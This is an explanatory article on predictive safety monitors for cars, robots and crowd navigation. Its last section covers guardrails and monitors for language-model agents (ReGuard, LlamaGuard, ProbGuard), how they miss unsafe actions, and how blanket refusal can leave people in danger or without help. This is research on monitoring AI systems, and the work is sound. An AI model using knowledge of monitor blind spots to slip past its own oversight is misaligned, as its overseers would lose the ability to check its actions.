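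The effect of γ depends on how often the filter runs. Oh and colleagues' filter runs 30 times a second, so in the example of the car and the standing pedestrian, driving on at 50 km/h reduces V by 0.46 metres per step. At γ = 0.7 the filter lets V fall by up to 30% per step, so it doesn't intervene until V falls to about 1.5 metres. It then raises the braking from zero to almost 90% of the maximum within about a fifth of a second. This is smoother than a sudden switch, but it starts only a tenth of a second earlier than the switch would.

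With γ = 0.97, the filter would start braking 31 metres from the pedestrian and would never need to brake harder than 5 m/s². But it would also slow the car for many pedestrians who were about to step out of the way. The racing filter uses a learned value and a more complicated car, so these distances don't apply to it.

Oh and colleagues chose γ = 0.7 by trying the filter themselves. They then tested ten values between 0 and 0.9 with a computer driver. Higher values made the driving smoother but changed the driver's inputs more, and 0.7 gave the best result when they weighted their measures of smoothness and control equally.

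The filter enforces only the rule in its code, whatever the value of γ. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares simulated cars that use a barrier filter with recorded human drivers on the same roundabout. In one case, the human driver waited 5.4 seconds for traffic already on the roundabout. The filtered car drove into the gap, and another car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The filter classified the entry as safe because its rule covers collisions but not right of way. All the cars in the simulation used the filter, so the test doesn't show how a human driver would have responded to being cut off.

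### Margins that grow with uncertainty

A barrier filter that treats its forecast as exact will keep the same distance from a person whether the forecast is good or bad. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, made the distance depend on the forecast's uncertainty. Their robot arm forecasts a person's hand position over the next second, and at each future moment τ it tries to keep a distance of at least

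d_min + min{ w × s(τ), d_min }

Here d_min is the normal minimum distance, s(τ) is the predicted spread of the hand's position along the line between the robot and the hand, and w is a weight. The min function caps the required distance at twice d_min. With d_min = 10 cm and w = 5, a spread of 1 cm raises the required distance to 15 cm, and a spread of 2 cm or more raises it to 20 cm.

The researchers compared three filters on a real robot. They tested them first with a wooden hand that a second robot moved suddenly upwards, then with one human operator who copied the movement. They counted a violation when the robot came more than 1 cm inside its safety boundary, even if it didn't touch the hand.

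| Filter | Average violations, wooden hand | Average violations, human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Current hand position only | 43.0 | 94.3 |
| Predicted hand position | 13.3 | 34.3 |
| Predicted position, with margin for uncertainty | 0.2 | 2.0 |

This is a rare direct comparison of a reactive filter and a predictive one on the same machine. Prediction alone removed about two-thirds of the violations in both tests. Some of that reduction may be due to the robot moving more slowly, since with the human operator it averaged 0.97 m/s under the reactive filter and 0.44 m/s under the predictive one. The tests were small, with five runs per filter for the wooden hand and three for the operator.

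The further improvement from the uncertainty margin is harder to interpret. Without that margin (w = 0), the new filter had 7 violations with the wooden hand, about half as many as the ordinary predictive filter. Raising w to 5, the highest value tested, reduced this to 0.2. At that setting, the required distance may often have been close to its maximum, since the one-second forecasts were off by 7.3 cm on average. A robot that always kept twice the normal distance might have done as well, but Busellato and colleagues didn't test one.

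The filter also doesn't guarantee the distance. When it can't find an action that satisfies every limit, it breaks one, which adds a penalty to its calculation. The penalty for breaking a limit based on a forecast is slightly lower when the forecast is uncertain. The spread estimates were good overall but least accurate for large errors. The 99% intervals contained 97.6% of the true positions, so they missed more than twice as often as intended.

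*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also adjusts margins to uncertainty, using a method related to conformal prediction. It reports that the robot acts earlier when its predictions of what the person will do are less certain.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 periods of time, or windows, and a hazard follows 100 of them. It detects 90% of the hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other windows:

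true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are true. If only 10 of the windows contained hazards, there would be 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) similarly argues that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn about collisions that weren't going to happen.

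The length of a window also matters. If each window lasts five minutes, 10,000 of them cover 35 days, and the patient gets about 14 false alarms and 2 or 3 true ones a day. A car that checks ten times a second completes 10,000 windows in 17 minutes. Neighbouring windows often share the same false alarm, so the car would interrupt fewer than 495 separate times, but nobody would accept close to that many. Results per hour or day are therefore more useful than percentages of windows.

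Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which go off at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which go off when the system detects a hazard but the driver doesn't. A predictive monitor is likely to produce many unnecessary alarms because it has to act before the outcome is certain. If a pedestrian walks quickly towards the kerb and then stops, an alert may have been sensible even though nothing happened.

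### Setting the threshold

A monitor should intervene when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. If preventing a hazard is worth R needless interventions, the monitor should act when the probability of the hazard is above

p = 1 / (R + 1)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example from medicine. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

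The same ratio shows whether a monitor is worth having. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* calculates net benefit as the true alarms minus the false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by p/(1 − p). At a 20% threshold, the monitor above scores 90 − 495 × 0.25 ≈ −34, so it does more harm than good. At 5%, it scores 90 − 495 × 0.053 ≈ 64. It breaks even when preventing one hazard is worth 5.5 needless interventions.

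The right threshold therefore depends on the intervention. The values of R and the hazard rates in this table are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

| Intervention | How often a hazard occurs | R | Threshold | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose alert | 1 in 100 windows | 50 | 2% | 2 |
| Suspending insulin | 1 in 100 windows | 20 | 5% | 5 |
| Emergency braking | 1 in 1,000,000 windows | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

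The last column shows how many times more common the warning sign must be before a hazard than at other times. For the monitor above, the sign is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times more common, which is enough to sound an alert or suspend insulin but far too few to trigger emergency braking. Braking has the lowest threshold in the table because a collision is so harmful, but it needs the strongest evidence because collisions are so rare. A needless emergency stop can also cause a rear-end collision.

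An alert's value depends on whether people respond to it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the system. If false alerts halve the chance that a patient responds, each true alert is worth half as much, so R falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to almost 4%. Setting a low threshold because alerts seem harmless may therefore make them less effective.

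The formula also assumes the monitor has to decide now, but often it can wait. A car can wait without added risk while V is well above zero, and the evidence may improve quickly. In the earlier crossing example, one step past the waiting spot raised the probability of crossing from 27% to 60%. Waiting is riskier for an insulin pump because every further dose stays in the body. It makes sense for the pump to act earlier and on weaker evidence, preferably by reducing the dose before stopping it. An alert has to come earlier than automatic action, so it usually relies on the weakest evidence.

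### A test with racing drivers

Oh and colleagues tested both types of filter with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants drove a racing car around the Silverstone circuit with one computer-controlled opponent. The researchers assigned 29 people to the barrier filter, 29 to the last-resort filter and 25 to no filter, and balanced the groups by driving experience.

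Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with either their assigned filter or no filter, then for five minutes without help again. Before the second session, the researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance. This partly controls for people driving differently because they think they are getting help.

In the second session, drivers with the barrier filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, and their overall failure rate was significantly lower, at close to zero. They also had fewer collisions with the opponent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Oh and colleagues suggest this is partly because they hadn't trained the filter against a hostile opponent. Unassisted drivers also often overtook too fast and ran off the track without hitting anyone, which may have kept their collision count low.

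The barrier filter had fewer failures of both types than the last-resort filter, but neither difference was significant. The two filters differed more clearly in how they intervened:

| | Barrier filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time intervening | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The second row combines the changes to steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. If these averages include the time when the filter did nothing, as the study's graphs do, the average change during an intervention was about 0.6 for the barrier filter and 1.5 for the last-resort filter. The barrier filter therefore intervened about 50% more often, but its corrections were on average less than half as large.

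Drivers with the barrier filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and found the drive smoother and more satisfying. Their sense of control didn't differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest loss. Drivers with the last-resort filter rated it less predictable than unassisted drivers rated the assistance they might have had. This finding is weak because answers to the two questions about predictability were inconsistent.

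Both filters used the same learned safety value, so the differences between their results come from how they intervene, not from better forecasts. The comparison with unassisted drivers tests the forecast and the intervention together. The study by Oh and colleagues didn't include a simple reactive filter, such as one that brakes near the edge of the track, so it doesn't show how much of the safety benefit came from prediction. People may also take risks in a simulator that they wouldn't take on a real track, because a simulated crash can't injure them.

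Barrier filters can make a robot's motion jerkier, and users don't always prefer them. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, added one to a simulated robot arm. In automatic tests, the arm spent less time touching obstacles than with a controller that weighed distance from obstacles against other goals, but its joints moved more jerkily. Ten people then operated the arm in virtual reality. Some preferred operating it without help, and others preferred automatic guidance combined with the barrier filter. The differences in their ratings weren't statistically significant.

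The third session of the racing study tested for over-reliance. The unassisted group's average time for the final lap improved from session to session. Both groups with filters were fastest in the second session, then slowed in the third and ended slightly behind the unassisted group. The assisted drivers may have relied on the filter to find the braking points and learned less about the track. But none of the differences in lap time was statistically significant, and losing a useful aid would slow people down even if they had learned normally. A lap took about three minutes, so the five-minute session probably left time for only one full lap, and a single mistake could have changed a driver's result.

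## How people's reactions change the forecast

A monitor's forecast affects how the car drives, which affects what people nearby do. Even the width of the forecast band can change their behavior. If the monitor predicts that a pedestrian will wait, but the band includes a step into the road, the car slows down and the pedestrian may cross. With a narrower band, the car would have kept its speed and the pedestrian would have waited, as predicted. The forecast error therefore depends partly on how the car responded to the forecast.

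### The assumption that breaks

The conformal guarantee holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. For pedestrian forecasts, this requires the car in the old recordings to have driven the way it does now.

Suppose a designer records 99 people crossing in front of a car, and the 95th smallest forecast error is 0.5 metres. The designer adds 0.5 metres to the car's safety margin, so the car brakes earlier and passes people more widely. Pedestrians respond by crossing sooner or changing direction, and a typical error grows to 0.8 metres. When ranked with the 99 recorded errors, a new error is no longer equally likely to take any position, because it usually lands near the top. The forecast may now be off by more than 0.5 metres for most pedestrians instead of one in 20.

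More recordings of the old driving would help measure the forecast errors under that driving more precisely, but not the errors under the new driving. Recordings of the new driving would give a new margin, which would change the driving again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

Changes that the system doesn't cause are easier to handle. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) propose a planner that observes a condition such as traffic density, generates synthetic recordings that match it, and uses them to set its prediction bands. A car can't do this as easily for reactions to its own driving, because those reactions depend on a plan it hasn't chosen yet.

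### Changing the plan in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit how far the plan can change at once, and they widen the margin in advance to allow for people's reactions to the change.

The car starts with a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that the designer knows is wide enough, such as 2 metres. It drives the resulting plan many times, and the method records the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions in each run. The method then takes a high percentile of these errors, q. If q is 0.8 metres, a radius of 0.8 metres would have been enough for that plan, but it may not be enough for the next one, which will pass closer to the pedestrian.

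The next step is to limit how much the new plan could change the pedestrian's path. This takes two numbers. One is the furthest the pedestrian's path can move for a given change in the car's controls, and the other is the most the controls can change for a given change in the radius. Their product, κ, is the furthest the pedestrian's path can move for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius therefore has to satisfy

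r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|

The new radius is on both sides because the allowance depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. When q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ)

With r_old = 2, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 metres. The radius has shrunk by 0.8 metres, so the pedestrian's path can have moved by at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres. Adding this to q gives the new radius of 1.2 metres. The car then drives the new plan, measures the errors again and repeats the calculation. If the next q is 0.75, the radius falls to 0.9 metres. If q exceeds the current radius, a similar formula widens the radius to more than q.

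The percentile is set higher than the coverage target because the sampled errors may happen to be unusually small. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, q is the 939th smallest error from 1,000 runs, rather than the 900th. With 200 runs, q is the 198th smallest, and with fewer than 150, the method can't give a radius.

### What the method assumes

The designer has to know a safe starting radius, which brings back the problem of choosing a worst case. The update formula also requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below one third.

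The assumption about people is that a small change in the car's driving can cause only a small change in the pedestrian's path. This is harder to accept. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is at least four seconds away and waits otherwise. A plan that brings the car a tenth of a second closer could change their decision and put them several metres from where they would have been.

Even for people who react smoothly, the guaranteed limit can be too loose to use, because the formula multiplies small sensitivities over every step of the forecast. For the simulated pedestrian in the paper, it gives a limit of roughly 190 metres of movement for a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity, even if the pedestrian and car stay at least 0.8 metres apart. No one can walk that far in the five seconds simulated. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow designers to estimate the sensitivity from data instead,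 but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy.

### Simulated results

In the simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who walked at 0.5 m/s and, when the car came close, moved away from it at up to an additional 1 m/s. By design, the predictor did not account for this reaction. With 1,000 runs per episode and a 90% coverage target, the radius shrank until it settled at about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed on target throughout.

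When the researchers left out the allowance and used each q directly as the next radius, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes. It recovered only once the radius stopped changing. Coverage also ended almost at zero with a radius of about 0.54 metres that was set once and never properly updated.

However, low coverage does not necessarily mean a high collision rate. This pedestrian always moved away from the car, so when the forecast was wrong, there would often have been more room than expected. A real pedestrian might instead speed up to cross first.

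A second simulation shows the difference between coverage and safety more clearly. One drone flew among five others, and its radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates. The drone moved towards its goal faster than with the simpler methods, but no method led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions. The allowance therefore improved efficiency in this test, but not safety. The researchers set κ to 0.6, which is too high for their proof that the radius settles to apply, but the radius still settled.

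Planning in episodes seriously limits a car in traffic. The plan stays fixed during each episode, so the car can't respond if the pedestrian does something unexpected, and it needs at least 150 similar encounters before each change of plan. The method might suit a shuttle that passes the same crossing all day, or a robot in a factory aisle. Even there, people who meet the machine every morning may learn how it behaves between episodes.

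### Methods with a guarantee only at the end

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, replace the repeated encounters with simulated ones. Their robot first makes a plan as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, measures the forecast errors, widens its margins and plans again. Before each movement, the robot repeats this loop until the plan stops changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

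If the robot stops iterating before convergence, its margins are based on people's reactions to the previous plan, not the one it is about to follow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore holds only after convergence, which may never happen. The margins also come from simulated people who follow a standard collision-avoidance program, so they will be wrong for anyone who reacts differently.

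Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration with new recordings, and also guarantee safety only once the recordings stop changing. Their method starts with no margin for forecast errors, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a street. They tested it with simulated vehicles that tried to avoid each other:

| Calibration | Two vehicles: forecasts missed (target 15%) | Two vehicles: successful trips | Three vehicles: forecasts missed (target 10%) | Three vehicles: successful trips |
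|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too confident with three. A designer therefore can't assume that people's reactions always make the forecast worse, and adding a standard extra margin won't fix the problem. Repeating the calibration corrected the coverage in both cases, but with three vehicles it improved the success rate only when Binny and Dixit also retrained the predictor. Without retraining, the margins began to drift again after more rounds.

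### The robot that freezes

A monitor that ignores people's reactions can also be too cautious. As it forecasts further ahead, the uncertainty bands around each person grow until they cover every route, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing-robot problem.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide wants to pass between two people whose bodies are 2.4 metres apart. It fits if the margin around each person is at most 0.9 metres. If the margin grows by half a metre for each second of forecast, the gap becomes too narrow beyond 1.8 seconds ahead, and the robot won't enter it.

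Better forecasts of each person don't fully solve the problem. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk. For example, if four people are walking side by side down a corridor, a forecast that ignores the robot correctly shows them filling the whole width, but they would move aside if the robot approached.

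*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) compared robot planners in 488 runs. A planner that forecast people's movements but ignored their cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that expected people to make room. The cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator with a remote control in crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre, while a reactive planner wasn't good enough above 0.55 people per square metre. This is some of the stronger evidence for prediction because it comes from real crowds, but the benefit depended on predicting how people would respond to the robot.

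The problem also occurs in milder forms in less dense crowds. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a driverless car creeping across a junction, and cites a threefold loss of performance at crowd densities too low to make robots stop completely.

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure how much excessive caution hinders a robot. When eight pedestrians walked towards the robot, a planner with adaptive conformal bands took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal within the time limit. A planner that only reacted to people's current positions came too close to someone in every run. Their own planner took 39 seconds, reached the goal in nine runs out of ten and had no collisions.

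Their planner penalises routes that enter the bands, then checks whether the route it chose stays outside them. If the route fails, the planner tries a set of slower or turning manoeuvres, and brakes if none passes. It also records every time it can't find an action that passes the check, so the designer can see how often the robot operates without a guarantee.

### When people don't make room

Expecting people to cooperate is dangerous if they don't. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot among pedestrians who yielded to it. The robot reached its goal in 99.2% of runs with similar pedestrians. With pedestrians who ignored it, it reached its goal in only 59.5% of runs and collided with someone in the rest. A robot trained among pedestrians who ignored it succeeded in at least 97% of runs with either group, but its path was about 50% longer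 when people were willing to yield.

The researchers then built a robot that estimates from each person's movements whether they are reacting to it. In a crowd with equal numbers of people who react and people who don't, its path averaged 13.6 metres, compared with 16.6 metres for the cautious robot, but it collided in 3.9% of runs, compared with 1.4%. Its estimates were right about 85% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, a comparable score was 73%. The researchers also tried the approach on a real robot, but they told it which people would yield, so that trial didn't test the estimates.

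### How long drivers take to resume control

People also adapt to machines over longer periods, as drivers may when software does most of the driving. Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. To give enough warning, the car has to forecast both when it will reach those limits and how quickly the driver will respond.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They define takeover time as the time from the request to take over to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Across 520 cases in the literature, the mean was 2.7 seconds, but individual means ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the mean was 1.1 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a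 warning long enough for the average driver is too short for many others. Drivers also need more time to understand the traffic than to touch the controls. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on a UK government website, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds for regaining that understanding.

In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. An alert that late would not help most drivers.

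The same Delft researchers had earlier tested how much time drivers need after they regain control. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) put 57 people in a motorway simulator at 100 km/h. Each person did a memory task while the car drove, then had seven seconds to take over and steer around a crash ahead. Each participant did this nine times, with varying amounts of traffic and memory tasks of varying difficulty.

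The drivers did best, and felt most comfortable, when they had five to six seconds left after regaining control. They needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so the car would have to warn them about eight seconds ahead, or 230 metres at that speed. It would therefore have to predict its own limits much further ahead than the two to four seconds suggested earlier for pedestrians.

But every driver in the experiment had the same seven seconds of warning, so the drivers with the most time left were those who had responded fastest. They may also have been more alert or more skilled, so the result doesn't prove that slower drivers would do as well with a longer warning.

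Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and closer calls. Harder memory tasks also led to closer calls, but had no significant effect on braking, steering or whether drivers felt they had enough time. A monitor that estimates how busy the driver is might therefore help less than one that accounts for the traffic.

### Attention and over-reliance

Giving drivers a longer warning changes the behaviour that the car predicts. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites a meta-analysis in which drivers generally took longer to respond when they had more time, although they also drove better afterwards. A predictor based on takeovers with seven seconds' warning would therefore tend to underestimate takeover times with 12 seconds' warning. As in the pedestrian problem, the old cases no longer match the new ones because the warning has changed.

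Very early warnings can also reduce attention. The 2025 paper describes an experiment in which drivers preferred seven seconds of warning, and paid more attention to their other task when they had nine. Drivers may also treat an early warning as a false alarm, since they can't yet see a problem.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulator studies respond later and avoid obstacles more aggressively after a period of automated driving, and that longer periods seem to make this worse. They caution that these results may not carry over to real roads. In 2024, Pipkorn and others found that after automation, drivers can take at least 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they do in normal manual driving. A driver can therefore have their hands on the wheel well before their attention has fully returned.

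Harsh steering after a late response may simply be a rushed attempt to avoid a crash, so these aftereffects don't show that drivers choose to take more risks because they trust the system. Oh and colleagues tested for over-reliance more directly in a racing simulator, but their results were inconclusive.

Both simulator experiments were also too short to show much about everyday use. In the Delft study, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, and participants knew to expect it. Someone who has commuted for a year without a request may respond very differently.

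## Predictive guardrails for language models that advise or act for people

A chatbot's advice can change what a user believes and does, and a model that acts as an agent can also send emails, buy things or control a machine on someone's behalf. Developers try to prevent harm with guardrails, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs while it runs. Most guardrails classify one output at a time. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a typical one from a study with real participants, in which a moderation classifier checked each reply before the participant saw it and the system replaced any flagged reply until one passed. A predictive guardrail instead estimates where the conversation or task is heading, so it may change an output that looks harmless now.

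### Harm that no single output reveals

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a file and emails the result. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses this example to show how a data leak can consist of steps that each look reasonable. If the email contains raw customer data, the harm comes from the combination of reading private records and sending out their contents.

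Companion chatbots can cause harm more gradually. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) describes five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. One warm reply to a lonely user may be harmless, but hundreds could move the user from one stage to the next.

A classifier that read the whole history could catch some of this without forecasting. A guardrail needs prediction when it must act before the history contains any sign of harm. In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests microwaving it in a bowl, and the child picks a metal one. The advice contains nothing harmful, and by the time the child mentions the bowl, it may already be in the microwave.

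### When refusing is unsafe

A typical guardrail blocks the output when it detects a problem. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this can cause an accident. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and the guardrail blocks its next command, the car carries on towards the obstacle. Refusal works as a fallback only if the situation stays safe while the model does nothing.

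In conversation, a refusal can also leave someone without help. *HRGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail against manipulation in relationships and tests it on dialogues split equally between attackers and victims. It scores protective help separately from refusal and tracks how often the guardrail wrongly refuses a victim. These measures would penalize a guardrail that avoided harmful replies by refusing everyone, including victims.

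### Conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac propose treating the interaction as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who controls the person. The AI chooses what to write, and the opponent chooses the most dangerous response that the person could plausibly give. The AI's words also change the person's beliefs and intentions, which affect the responses available later. The safety value function described earlier then becomes

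V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, of the smallest future ℓ(z)

Here z is the AI's internal representation of the interaction, such as an encoding of the conversation so far, and ℓ(z) is the margin before a critical human need goes unmet. As before, a value of at least zero means that the AI can still avoid failure, in this case no matter what the person does within the assumed limits.

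The bowl example shows how much depends on those limits:

| Chatbot's reply | Worst outcome if the child follows instructions | Worst outcome if the child may ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| "Put it in a bowl" | Metal bowl | Metal bowl |
| "Use a glass bowl, never metal" | Glass bowl | Metal bowl |
| "I can't help with that" | Metal bowl | Metal bowl |

Refusing is no safer than the vague advice, because the child may try anyway. The specific advice is safe only if the designer assumes that the child will follow it. Without that assumption, no reply is safe, so the game can't be used to choose one.

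For a robot arm, the equivalent assumption is a measurable limit on how fast a person's hand can move. Nothing comparable limits what someone might do after reading a message. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could rule out reckless behaviour, such as a person knowingly taking a harmful action. That might be reasonable for cooking advice, but it would exclude users at risk of self-harm, who are among the people the paper aims to protect.

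To make the game work, designers would need a model of the person's beliefs and intentions, how each message changes them, and what the person might then do. They would also need a model of the outside world, including which bowls are in the kitchen, and a definition of failure. Some needs can be written as general rules or drawn from common sense, but the AI has to learn personal ones, such as an allergy, from the user.

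Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter built this way prevents failure if the person stays within the assumed limits and the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. But the proof covers only states that the AI recognises as failures, so the guarantee can hold even when a chatbot's replies distress someone and the chatbot doesn't detect it. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect learned models to provide only statistical assurances, and warn that a system able to plan around people's reactions could be used to manipulate them. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a filter.

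### ReGuard: learning from outcomes

Pandya, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues built ReGuard, a guardrail that puts part of this proposal into practice. It learns from the outcome of each action, as measured in a simulator, rather than from text that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In a driving task, the safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in a shopping task it is the budget minus the total in the basket.

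ReGuard is a small language model that reads a written description of the situation and gives each possible action a safety value. Leaving out a discount for later steps, training aims for

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ is the next state of the world, z′ is the model's representation of it, and a′ is the next action. Q has the same meaning as in the barrier-function filters described earlier. The driving version also takes into account whether the car reaches its goal.

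The monitor and the recovery policy use the same values. Suppose another model proposes driving straight on, which has a value of −0.2, while steering left has the highest value, 0.3. The negative value triggers an intervention, and ReGuard steers left. Training the two together fits the monitor to what this particular recovery policy can do, so the monitor should intervene while recovery is still possible.

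Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself on a short road with two fixed obstacles:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full knowledge of the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter that used the car's exact position and heading, although ReGuard received only text. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because ReGuard had trained on this task for 66 hours. In the shopping task, an untrained GPT-4o matched ReGuard, with both staying within budget for seven of eight starting baskets.

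ReGuard overestimated how often its recovery policy would succeed. Its true negative rate was 0.56, meaning that it detected only 56% of the actions that led to situations the policy couldn't recover from and approved the other 44% as safe. It almost never rejected an action from which recovery was possible, so most of its errors were of the more dangerous kind.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three other language models. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, that they had trained to detect whether the next action would cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate because it ended the run when it detected danger, which a real car can't do at speed. With it, the cars reached their goal no more often than with no guardrail.

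They then gave LlamaGuard a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when driving alone. The success rate still barely improved, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and triggered the policy too late. This is fairly direct evidence that prediction helps, since a good fallback was available and the main problem was timing.

### Advising a simulated driver

In another experiment, ReGuard could only give written advice to a driver, who decided what to do. The driver was itself a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReGuard gave advice when its monitor judged the driver's intended action to be unsafe:

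| Simulated driver | Failures | Safe arrivals | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54.7% → 25.4% | 44.9% → 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Told to heed only urgent advice | 67.8% → 57.1% | 26.4% → 41.6% | 72.4% |

For the first driver, failures fell by 29 percentage points but safe arrivals rose by only 19. In about 10% of the runs with advice, the car neither failed nor reached its goal. The second driver still failed more than half the time.

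ReGuard also had a large advantage because its prompt contained the correct action, which the filter had calculated with full knowledge of the state. The experiment therefore tests whether ReGuard can choose when to speak and persuade the driver, but not whether it can work out what to advise. A related comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the correct answer. When an untrained model received the same answer and gave advice at every step, the first driver arrived safely in 82.4% of runs, compared with 84.9% when ReGuard advised at every step. Training helped more with the second driver, raising safe arrivals from 42.9% to 53.3%.

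ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instruction to the second driver in capital letters. A real driver who received urgent warnings at 72% of steps would probably start to ignore them. Language models are also imperfect stand-ins for drivers. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) compared two language models with people in a simulated merging task. One model left larger safety margins than people do, and the other matched the average human gap but often crashed.

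### ProbGuard and Markov chains

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and treats each combination as a state. It then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

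One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose the recorded runs give these probabilities for each step:

| Current state | Next: attended | Next: unattended | Next: away too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on, robot in kitchen (attended) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Stove on, robot elsewhere (unattended) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
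| Away too long (unsafe) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

From the unattended state, the probability of staying safe for one step is 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. From the attended state it is 1. Longer horizons build on these values:

two steps, attended: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.99

two steps, unattended: 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.87

three steps, attended: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.87 ≈ 0.98

three steps, unattended: 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.87 ≈ 0.86

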